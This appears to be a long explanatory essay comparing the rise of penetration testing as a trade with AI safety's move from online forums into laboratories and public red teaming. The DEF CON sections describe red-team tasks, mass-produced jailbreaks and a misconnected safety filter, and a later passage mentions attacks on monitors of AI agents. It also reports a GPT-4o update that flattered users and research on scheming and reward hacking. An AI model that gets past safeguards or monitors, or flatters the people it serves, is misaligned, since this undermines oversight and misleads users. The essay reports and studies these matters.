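In Adel the testers found a courthouse door unlocked. They shut it, let it lock, and opened it again by slipping a piece of plastic cutting board through the gap. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. When the first deputy arrived, they came downstairs with their hands raised and gave him their driver's licenses and the letter. A sergeant called Andrew Shirley, one of its signers, and at 12:53 a.m. told the other officers that the two men were "good to go". The testers stayed to tell stories about their work, and one deputy said he wanted a job like that.

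Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived about three minutes later and asked whether they realized the building belonged to the county, not the court. In less than a minute, he decided to send them to jail. He later conceded that he hadn't spoken to any state employee before ordering the arrest.

The letter had convinced the officers that the testers weren't burglars, but it couldn't give the courts any new power over the building. The client's confirmation may also have been less firm than the testers' lawyers suggest. Shirley wrote that he had told the sergeant he "thought it covered the situation". KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), citing the technology site Ars Technica, reported that one contact on the letter didn't answer and that another doubted the men had permission to break in. An officer could reasonably have wanted to check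 further, though the sheriff could have done this without jailing anyone.

### Burglary, trespass and $600,000

DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglary tools. A magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said nobody had told her that the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known.

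State senators were angry with the courts as well as with Coalfire. One complained that a branch of government had "contracted with a company to commit crimes". Associated Press (2019) reported that the courts hired an outside law firm to investigate, which found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision but no bad faith. The firm thought the courts could probably manage security in their own parts of a courthouse, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but found it unclear whether they could do so in the rest of the building. Iowa's chief justice then banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. He also required lawyers to review every contract and court administrators to consult local officials.

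Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on January 30, 2020. Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) treated this as a vindication, but the county attorney had agreed only that further prosecution wasn't in the best interests of justice or the public. The arrests also stayed on record, and Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity he knew of no legal way to remove them from the federal database.

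In 2021 the testers sued Dallas County and Leonard. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to pay $600,000, eight times the price of the original contract, according to a statement by the testers' lawyer, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). Diaz called the case a turf war between the sheriff and the courts, and noted that the courts were immune from suit.

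The testers said in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirmed their work was authorized. The settlement shows that the county preferred paying to going to trial, but no court decided whether Iowa's judges can authorize a break-in at a county building. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) noted that Leonard kept insisting the testers' actions were illegal after the charges were dropped.

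McAndrew admitted that Coalfire hadn't understood who owned what. He said that if a security chief told a tester to test a list of internet addresses, the tester would typically accept that as enough permission. He now wondered when a lawyer should check such permission. The same mistake is easy to make with computers, since a client may rent its servers from another company that has never agreed to a test.

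Chris Nickerson, who ran a rival testing firm, blamed Coalfire for planning poorly and failing to educate its client. He and McAndrew agreed that the industry had no good standard for such jobs. But Nickerson had helped write the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a free guide that practitioners began in 2009. Its questions for clients include whether a building is shared, as the courthouse was. The guide is voluntary, so testing companies don't have to ask that question.

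### What the certificates test

The best-known credentials cover very different things, and some apply to companies as well as people.

| Credential | Who runs it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| CISSP (1994) | ISC2, a membership association | An exam of 100 to 150 questions across eight areas of security, and five years of relevant paid work |
| CEH, or Certified Ethical Hacker (2003) | EC-Council, a training company | 125 multiple-choice questions on a syllabus of attack methods and tools |
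| OSCP | OffSec, a training company | Nearly 24 hours to break into a set of machines, then another 24 to write a report |
| CREST (2006) | A British nonprofit | Exams for testers, and a review of a company's methods and procedures |
| CHECK | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Government approval of a company to test public-sector systems, with qualified and security-cleared staff |

A CISSP holder may never have attacked a computer, because the certificate is meant for people who design or manage a whole security program. The CEH exam tests knowledge of the methods in its syllabus, and EC-Council later added a separate practical exam. OSCP comes closest to the hackers' old rule of judging people only by what they can do, because candidates need no degree or job history and the exam isn't multiple choice.

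None of these certificates gives its holder permission to test anything. A medical license lets a doctor do things to consenting patients that would be crimes for anyone else. A penetration tester has no such license and depends entirely on consent from someone entitled to give it. In Adel, the officers looked at the men's driver's licenses and the letter, then called the client. More certificates might have persuaded the officers sooner that the men were professionals, but the sergeant already thought that likely.

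Accrediting companies addresses what went wrong in Iowa more directly than certifying individual testers does. The testers there had the skill to get in, but their contract was badly written. A reviewer could ask how a company checks its clients' authority before sending anyone out. An accredited company can still be misled by a client that doesn't know the limits of its authority.

### Tests and certificates required by rule

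Much of the demand for penetration testing came from rules. Since 2004, the payment-card companies' security standard has required businesses that handle card data to have a penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes to their systems. The tester must be qualified and independent of the people who run the systems, but doesn't need any particular certificate.

In 2005 the US Defense Department issued a manual requiring its security staff, including contractors, to hold commercial credentials from an approved list, which included CISSP and, from 2010, CEH. Recruiters at DEF CON could watch a hacker work, but the department had tens of thousands of posts to fill and needed something a personnel office could check. The requirement also gave people a reason to buy a certificate even if it taught them nothing. In 2023 the department began accepting suitable degrees or training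 instead.

A required test can easily become a formality. Suppose, with invented prices, that one company charges $2,000 to run an automated scanner for a day, and another charges $20,000 to attack the system by hand for two weeks. Both deliver a report titled "penetration test". A client that wants to find its flaws may pay for the second, but one that only needs to satisfy an auditor has little reason to pay more than $2,000. It may even prefer a test that finds little, because it would have to fix any flaws the test found.

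In 1998, L0pht told the Senate about a firm that had declared insecure systems safe. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard grew out of an argument among testers over whether the tests their industry sold had any value. The card industry's standards body later tightened its penetration testing rule, requiring businesses to follow a recognized method from 2015, and published guidance on how a penetration test differs from a vulnerability scan. A scan alone no longer met the rule, but the client still chooses and pays the tester.

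### Whether certificates predict skill

There is little direct evidence on whether certified penetration testers do better work than uncertified ones. A good study would give both groups the same systems to test and compare how many flaws they found, and nobody appears to have published one on any scale. Salary surveys are common, but they show what employers pay for, not how well testers work.

In 2010 a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that existing certificates created a false sense of security and rewarded knowledge of how to document compliance more than the ability to reduce risk. The report relied on expert judgment and did not measure certificate holders' performance.

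Research on hiring in general gives some support to both kinds of exam. In a 2022 reanalysis of decades of studies, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that job performance correlated at about 0.40 with scores on job-knowledge tests and 0.33 with scores on tests in which candidates do a sample of the work (1 would mean perfect prediction). These figures are a reason to doubt the common assumption among hackers that only a practical exam is of any use to employers. They don't show that a CISSP is a better guide than an OSCP, because few of the jobs studied resembled penetration testing and each knowledge test was designed for a particular job.

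Practical exams can also leak. In 2020 someone published files that appeared to help employees of a large British testing company rehearse for CREST's exams, and CREST opened an investigation. An exam that uses a limited set of machines measures skill less well once candidates know what is on them.

### Sorting good hackers from bad

Certificates also let the industry choose its members. In MPICT's *Wear a White Hat* (2011), a college teacher says that when he applied to take an exam from ISC2, the body behind CISSP, the form asked him not to associate with hackers. He refused because he constantly associated with them through teaching ethical hacking, speaking at DEF CON and writing for 2600. ISC2 accepted his explanation and let him take the exam.

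He paraphrases the question on the form, which may have referred only to criminal hackers. ISC2 was also willing to make an exception for a teacher with a respectable job. A 19-year-old with the same friends and no employer might have had more trouble, or might have seen the question and not applied.

Leonie Tanczer, a lecturer in international security at University College London, interviewed IT and security professionals about how they saw hackers. She found that they decided who belonged in their field by which identities and behavior they considered acceptable. This was difficult partly because "hacker" and "security researcher" often described the same activity. Tanczer compared hackers' moral standing to a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist that has only one side. Someone walking along it reaches what looked like the opposite side without crossing an edge, much as a hacker's reputation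 can go from bad to good without a clear moment when it changed.

The comparison fits people such as Mudge, whom senators praised for knowledge that might have worried an employer. It fits the formal schemes less well, because they restrict who can qualify. CHECK's security clearance can exclude someone with a criminal record or too little time living in Britain, however skilled they are. This is understandable for people who will see the weaknesses of government systems, but it keeps out some of the hackers whose methods the industry adopted. Cost keeps out others, since OffSec's course and exam together cost well over $1,000. Tanczer's interviews can show how insiders decided who belonged, but not how many capable people were left out.

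### Whether to make it a profession

In 2013 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?*, which advised against professionalizing the field as a whole. The work was too varied to count as one occupation, and the knowledge changed too fast for a fixed standard to keep up. Employers were also short of staff, and formal requirements could shut out talented people who had learned in unusual ways.

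The council still recommended considering professional standards for one occupation at a time, once the work was well defined and a clear problem, such as poor skills or a lack of accountability, outweighed the harm of keeping people out. Penetration testing meets some of these conditions, because the work is fairly distinct and a client often can't tell a good test from a bad one. But the strongest candidates in 2013 included self-taught people, whom the council particularly wanted to protect.

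Britain chose a more unified approach. The UK Cyber Security Council, which the government set up in 2021, received a royal charter and began awarding chartered titles in 2023. Security testing is one of its specialisms. Assessors look at a candidate's experience and competence, and title holders must follow a code of ethics. The titles are voluntary for most work, though the government has begun to require them for people who lead CHECK tests.

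By the usual sociological tests, penetration testing is only partly a profession. It has plenty of credentials, but employers don't agree on a single training route. It has codes of conduct, and ISC2 can revoke a member's certificate for breaking one, but in most countries the former member can still sell penetration tests. The CHECK scheme controls who may do certain government work but doesn't cover work for private clients.

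Since 2022, Singapore has required a license from anyone who sells penetration testing there, and applicants must show that they are fit and proper to hold one. Licensed testers must still get the system owner's permission for each job.

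## AI safety's move from online forums to laboratory jobs

Hackers spent years attacking software companies before going to work for them. But when AI safety's first members were arguing on mailing lists around 2000, hardly any company was trying to build the AI systems they feared. Some of those members and their donors later helped start the companies that did.

### From SL4 to LessWrong

*My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early member, begins in the late 1990s on Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Another subscriber, Eliezer Yudkowsky, complained that most people couldn't think coherently about inventions too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew. He started a separate list, SL4 (Shock Level 4), for the most shocking ideas. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to February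 6, 2000.

The list's biggest subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky had at first wanted to hurry its arrival, according to *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025). On SL4 he argued that it would be dangerous, and the memoir's author eventually agreed. In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

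Yudkowsky wanted help with the problem but didn't think SL4's members reasoned well enough to give it. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes him trying to teach them Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs based on evidence, then going largely quiet to do research himself. When his research went too slowly, he decided to start by teaching people to think, hoping that some would become AI safety researchers. From November 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In early 2009 he used his posts there to start LessWrong, a site where readers could also post.

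LessWrong's founder had recruitment in mind from the start, whereas employers had found hackers on Bugtraq by accident. The site's audience was small, with over 15,000 page views a day at its peak. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting, partly because so many of them lived in the San Francisco Bay Area by then and could talk in person. The memoir's author had moved into a group house there with another SL4 veteran. The institute had also moved to the Bay Area. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the investor Peter Thiel became a key donor to the institute between 2004 and 2009.

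More money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. The memoir's author hadn't felt drawn to it, but joined after it "started to eat AI safety".

### Helping to start the laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Hagey credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of the founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel, who invested in it. Legg took part in a series of interviews LessWrong published with AI researchers about the risks. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates his interview to 2011 and calls it very candid. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century.

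Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, published a conversation in which Tallinn told its co-founder Holden Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the institute's research, and he thought that pointing out the problem was by far its most important contribution.

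Both men later put money into laboratories, Karnofsky through Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) lists the main investments and grants.

| Laboratory | Founded | Money from people and funds close to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Early investments from Tallinn and Elon Musk |
| OpenAI | 2015 | $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy |
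| Anthropic | 2021 | Investments from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (Open Philanthropy's main donor) and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ($500 million) |

OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator, and that some of OpenAI's staff later split off to form Anthropic. Kokotajlo joined years after the founding, so he was repeating what others had told him. But the founders' emails, released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, support his account. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build AGI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

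Altman has also acknowledged the forums' influence on OpenAI. In February 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because he was teasing a man who thought the laboratories were endangering everyone, but Hagey also reports that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind raise money.

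In the 2010s the field also gained problems that engineers could work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' fears into a technical research agenda. One of the five problems in the 2016 paper was reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote that paper, soon moved to OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

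The funders and the researchers were often friends. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

The grant's main purpose was to get Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. In the discussion under Remmelt's list, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called it quite likely the best grant the foundation had made, because the seat made OpenAI easier to influence. Nick Laing replied that speeding up the race to AGI even slightly might outweigh that benefit. Greenblatt said he would happily accept 0.001 percent more speed in return for 5 percent more attention to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But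 he believed the true acceleration was far greater, estimating that people from effective altruism and similar circles who worked at OpenAI had brought AGI forward by six months to three years. He thought the money itself hardly mattered.

Laing thought this made the grant look worse. Greenblatt answered that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. Neither man had data, and Karnofsky himself said it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world.

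That was in July 2023. In November the board, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman. Toner's seat gave safety advocates a vote but not the support of the employees, nearly all of whom threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

L0pht's members could examine Windows for flaws in a loft and publish what they found, and they needed a vendor's cooperation only when they wanted its money. Early AI safety researchers had no dangerous product to test, but they used arguments to persuade some of the people who were starting companies. Once the researchers had large language models to examine, the most capable ones ran inside companies that their donors and friends had helped to build.

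### Counting the field

The most detailed public count of the field is one researcher's spreadsheet.

| Full-time workers, estimated | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

For the 2025 figures, its author used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The technical list has 70 entries, and its total headcount has grown by about 21 percent a year. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

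Readers pointed out larger problems. The spreadsheet mostly counts people at organizations known for AI safety, so it misses many Chinese institutes, as well as university researchers who do the same work under another name. It also overcounts some broad research centers. It counts 25 people at one in Cambridge, but a staff member there thought only about a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

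Safety staff are hardest to count at the laboratories. The spreadsheet lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about a seventh of the technical total. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" worked on improving models' behavior by adjusting their output, mainly in the teams that finish a model's training. The same training makes a chatbot more useful, so not everyone would call it safety work. If all of it counts, the laboratories employ roughly half of the technical field. By either count, these people are a small part of the companies' staff. Across five laboratories, Arb Research put the share of staff on safety teams at under 5 percent at the highest and under 1 percent at the lowest.

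Another personal compilation counts events instead of people, listing 323 grants, papers, new organizations and other events up to June 2026. Philosophy and strategy made up 67 percent of the events before 2014 but only 6 percent from 2024 on, when technical work made up about 60 percent. Governments and companies together accounted for half of the recent events, up from almost none at first. The 67 percent represents only six events out of nine. The compilation also covers recent years much more thoroughly, and it dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late. The overall direction is probably right, though. In 2024 MIRI itself turned from technical research to public communication and policy.

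In 2026 the owner of a job-listing site for the field described a similar change in hiring. Laboratories and government institutes most wanted people to do evaluations, which test what a model can do, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to fix its weaknesses. They also wanted people to judge when a model's abilities had become dangerous. Of all the jobs in AI safety, these are the closest to what hackers do. The owner also said that fewer of the jobs had "AI safety" in the title. This account was based on one person's reading of career pages, gave no totals, and also served to advertise the site. But institutions have been dropping the word "safety" too. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

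### How newcomers get in

Many newcomers start with a fellowship. The best known, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Much of the money for such programs, and for Transformer itself, comes from donors close to effective altruism. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

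Newcomers can also show their work on LessWrong, which requires no degree, much as hackers did on Bugtraq. Luke Muehlhauser, an early example, had been writing on the forum when the Singularity Institute hired him. It introduced him as a research fellow in September 2011 (MIRI, 2011), and within a few months he was running the institute.

The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Applicants must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the recommended way to do so is to post a lot of excellent work on LessWrong. The forum's moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The Boston hackers' private bulletin boards had a similar rule, under which a good job was no substitute for a reputation among the members.

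Personal contacts also matter. Alex Altair, who had just vetted applicants for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to check a stranger. This makes sense for a team of about five people with little time, but it puts capable strangers at a disadvantage.

These routes also favor researchers, who can show their ability with a clever post about alignment. Lawyers and managers have no obvious equivalent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, guneyulasturker generally praised how the movement had built up AI safety but said the training had become too narrowly suited to researchers.

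### The "epistemic culture" study

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the field's members form an "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities, which are forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. According to the paper, these activities spread the community's ideas and recruit people who produce more of the same kind of work.

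They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and finds the forums. The student is persuaded by what people say there and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student then gets a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. One community has influenced the student's idea of the problem, choice of job and view of the evidence.

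The study explains how mistaken beliefs could survive in such a community, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are mistaken. Doctors also learn shared methods from people who already use them. The greater concern is whether outsiders can check the results. Researchers who study how computers process language complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, kept rediscovering known methods because they ignored mainstream academic conferences. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish through academic channels, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

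They also have a practical reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Academics weren't always welcoming, either. Krueger said most had until recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and a New Statesman (2025) review still called Yudkowsky "not a serious person".

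When someone posted the study's introduction on LessWrong, the few replies concerned its style and formatting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addressed its argument, accepting that the community risked becoming a monoculture but noting that Ahmed and colleagues had proposed no standards for its research. It proposed a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to disprove their own claims. The code would help outsiders challenge published work, but would do less to help research that nobody starts because no funder or friend finds it interesting.

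*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that scholars have also blamed AI safety's ties to effective altruism for making the field ideologically uniform and excluding outside voices. The paper describes how AI safety researchers relate to those in AI ethics, a neighboring field concerned with matters such as fairness and privacy. The two groups may confront each other, ignore each other, coexist but work separately, or try to connect their fields.

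### Whether outside hiring has changed the field

The field is not entirely closed, and has hired people who never belonged to the forums. Britain's AI Security Institute made Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, one of its research directors. In 2025 he and his colleagues sharply criticized the field's studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its users. They compared these studies to 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning language, and warned that a small group of like-minded researchers could easily read too much into a model's behavior.

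But many of the institutions remain closely connected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Its staff have included people from the laboratories and from effective altruism organizations, including Coefficient Giving. Christiano later led safety at the US government's AI testing center and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, but outsiders cannot verify this.

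No laboratory appears to have published a survey of its safety staff's backgrounds, so nobody can say what share came through the forums. The nearest evidence is the opinions of 17 people in the field who were interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). When asked what big mistakes the field had made, some said it had been too insular or had supported the leading AI companies.

AI safety can grow several times larger without becoming much more varied if most new researchers come through the same few fellowships, with money from the same few donors. DEF CON, by contrast, changed when web developers arrived from ordinary jobs without having been through the hacker underground.

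### The case for working inside

People who take laboratory jobs expect access and influence. Outsiders can usually query a finished model, but they can't examine its inner workings or argue against a launch in the meeting where the laboratory decides on it. Krueger said many researchers felt they had to work in industry to study the best models. But some laboratory employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics.

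Safety work has changed when and how some models were released. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models because it couldn't rule out, after testing, that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. It added filters against such requests and tightened security around the model's files. Anthropic is the main source for both accounts, and it benefits from a reputation for caution.

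OpenAI's update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows how a company can override a warning. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it had done well in other tests and in a trial with users. The new version flattered people so excessively that OpenAI withdrew it within days. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch.

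Safety work inside the companies can also help them go faster. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a way to train AI systems from people's judgments of their behavior, which they had developed as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for ordinary people. As the rest of AI research adopted the technique, the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to a count that accompanies the dataset of 323 events. Safety researchers can fairly claim that their method now shapes most chatbots, but it also helped create the commercial race that many of them fear.

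### Dependence and silence

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. One participant in the forum debate about Open Philanthropy's grant took this as a sign that the grant had been worthwhile. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI acquired later. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 total would be less than a thousandth of its total four years later.

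The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Former staff told Fortune that it had never received the promised share. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then went to lead similar work at Anthropic, so he evidently still thought it worth doing inside a laboratory. OpenAI broke up its AGI readiness team that October and its mission alignment team in February 2026. Some members of these teams moved to other jobs in the company. Arb Research still found several safety teams there in 2025, though OpenAI had not named any of them as Superalignment's successor.

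The month Leike left, Vox revealed one reason so few former employees had criticized OpenAI. The company had been asking people who left to promise never to disparage it, and never to mention the promise. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It removed the terms and released most former employees from them. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them.

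Laboratories can also discourage criticism before anyone writes it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said people avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. This is one anonymous account, but if it is right, the damage would be hard to see from outside because researchers would never start the papers. By contrast, @stake's dismissal of Dan Geer after he criticized Microsoft was public.

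Employees have more power when they act together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, published a letter asking the companies to let staff raise concerns in public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter. A company can't easily dismiss or replace that many skilled people, especially when its rivals would hire them.

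Signatures don't oblige a company to do anything, though. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a nonbinding set of guidelines for developing AI safely that came from a 2017 conference. Google's employees had more effect in 2018, when thousands of them objected to a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

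The letter that brought Altman back to OpenAI got the fastest result. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, and the directors they defeated included some of those most concerned about safety.

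## AI red teaming, flaw reports and outside audits

An AI company's staff can test a model before its release, but outsiders usually need the company's permission and often its computers. In August 2023, several AI companies let anyone at DEF CON test their models. Outside testing has since become an occupation, with bounties and nonprofit testers, and Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028.

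### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other developers supplied language models for the Generative Red Team Challenge. About 2,500 people lined up before the doors opened, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House science office, called the challenge the first public red-teaming event of its kind.

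*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that each player had 50 minutes to try 21 tasks and that winners got an expensive graphics card. One task was to make the model claim a qualification it didn't have, such as a therapist's license. In another, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the player had to get it to grant administrator rights. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) compared the format to DEF CON's older capture-the-flag contest.

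Over two and a half days, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. That is about 74 messages each, enough to find a false claim by a chatbot but too few to measure how often it makes them. The organizers' later report found that the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary chatbot use, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also get in the way of ordinary users.

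The event covered only text, though some models could already produce pictures and sound. Researchers at Humane Intelligence, one of the organizers, said public red teaming couldn't replace other safety measures, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). Players earned points when they succeeded, but the contest didn't require any company to respond to the findings.

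### Flaw reports at DEF CON in 2024

The next year's event had a panel to respond to each report. It used a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. People responsible for the model's safety sat at a table in the corner of the room. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 hackers filed 200 reports in two days. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event less flashy and more procedural than the first.

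The organizers defined a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated purpose and limits. To state these, they wrote a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how it did in tests, and deliberately claimed too much in it. A hacker then had to show, with evidence, that the model's behavior contradicted one of these claims and that the failure mattered.

Most early reports contained one prompt and one bad answer. A single successful break-in proves that a program has a vulnerability, but everyone already knew that OLMo sometimes gave bad answers. The panel wanted evidence of a pattern, such as a whole category of harmful requests that the model's filter missed. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for a good single example and $500 for a pattern. Hackers then mass-produced individual jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and the panel had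 stopped paying for them by the end of the first day.

One security engineer was frustrated by both decisions, but he kept talking to the panel and learned to demonstrate patterns. He earned $2,350, just under a third of the total paid. A policy researcher read the model card closely. It seemed to allow legal advice, so the researcher showed OLMo giving legal advice that was wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to rule out that use.

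The reports also exposed a mistake in how the organizers had connected OLMo to its filter, a separate model called WildGuard. When WildGuard caught a harmful request, it should have triggered a fixed refusal. Instead, the system prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. The players couldn't see this setup, and some reported its effects without knowing the cause.

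McGregor and colleagues put the total payout at $7,400. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a DEF CON Franklin report from the convention and the University of Chicago, puts it at $7,850, shared by 48 people. About nine in ten participants earned nothing, much as in Hack the Pentagon.

### Testing for show

The almanac's section on the event is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported that the almanac came out in February 2025, just before heads of state and AI executives met in Paris. Sven Cattell, who led DEF CON's AI Village and had run both events, was criticizing a practice he had helped make popular.

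Cattell argued that the public can't properly red-team a model unless its maker clearly states what it should do. He also thought AI companies often used "red teaming" to mean running a set of known tests and reporting the scores, whereas a software red team looks for unknown problems. He wanted permanent programs for reporting flaws, and he wanted reports to cover the tests as well as the models, since tests can be wrong too. He thought no developer could make a model impossible to break, but a developer could make each break take substantial resources and work only briefly.

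His criticism is narrower than the title. He thought hackers working for bounties did excellent work, and said that on some security topics, participants in 2024 had written better tests than the existing ones.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) had reached a similar conclusion from six cases, including the first DEF CON event and companies' own tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened afterward, and companies didn't disclose all their methods. The paper argued that red teaming could be useful, but that treating it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

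A test isn't just for show if a bad result can change what the company does. The Allen Institute made a small but visible change to its model card during the 2024 event. When a company says only that experts red-teamed a model, outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on the results. The company may have overridden the testers, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

### Agents and private tests

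Testing has changed since both events, which used models that answered questions. By 2026 companies were running large numbers of agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had argued in January 2025 that a model could be dangerous inside a company before its release, so a test just before launch could come too late. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

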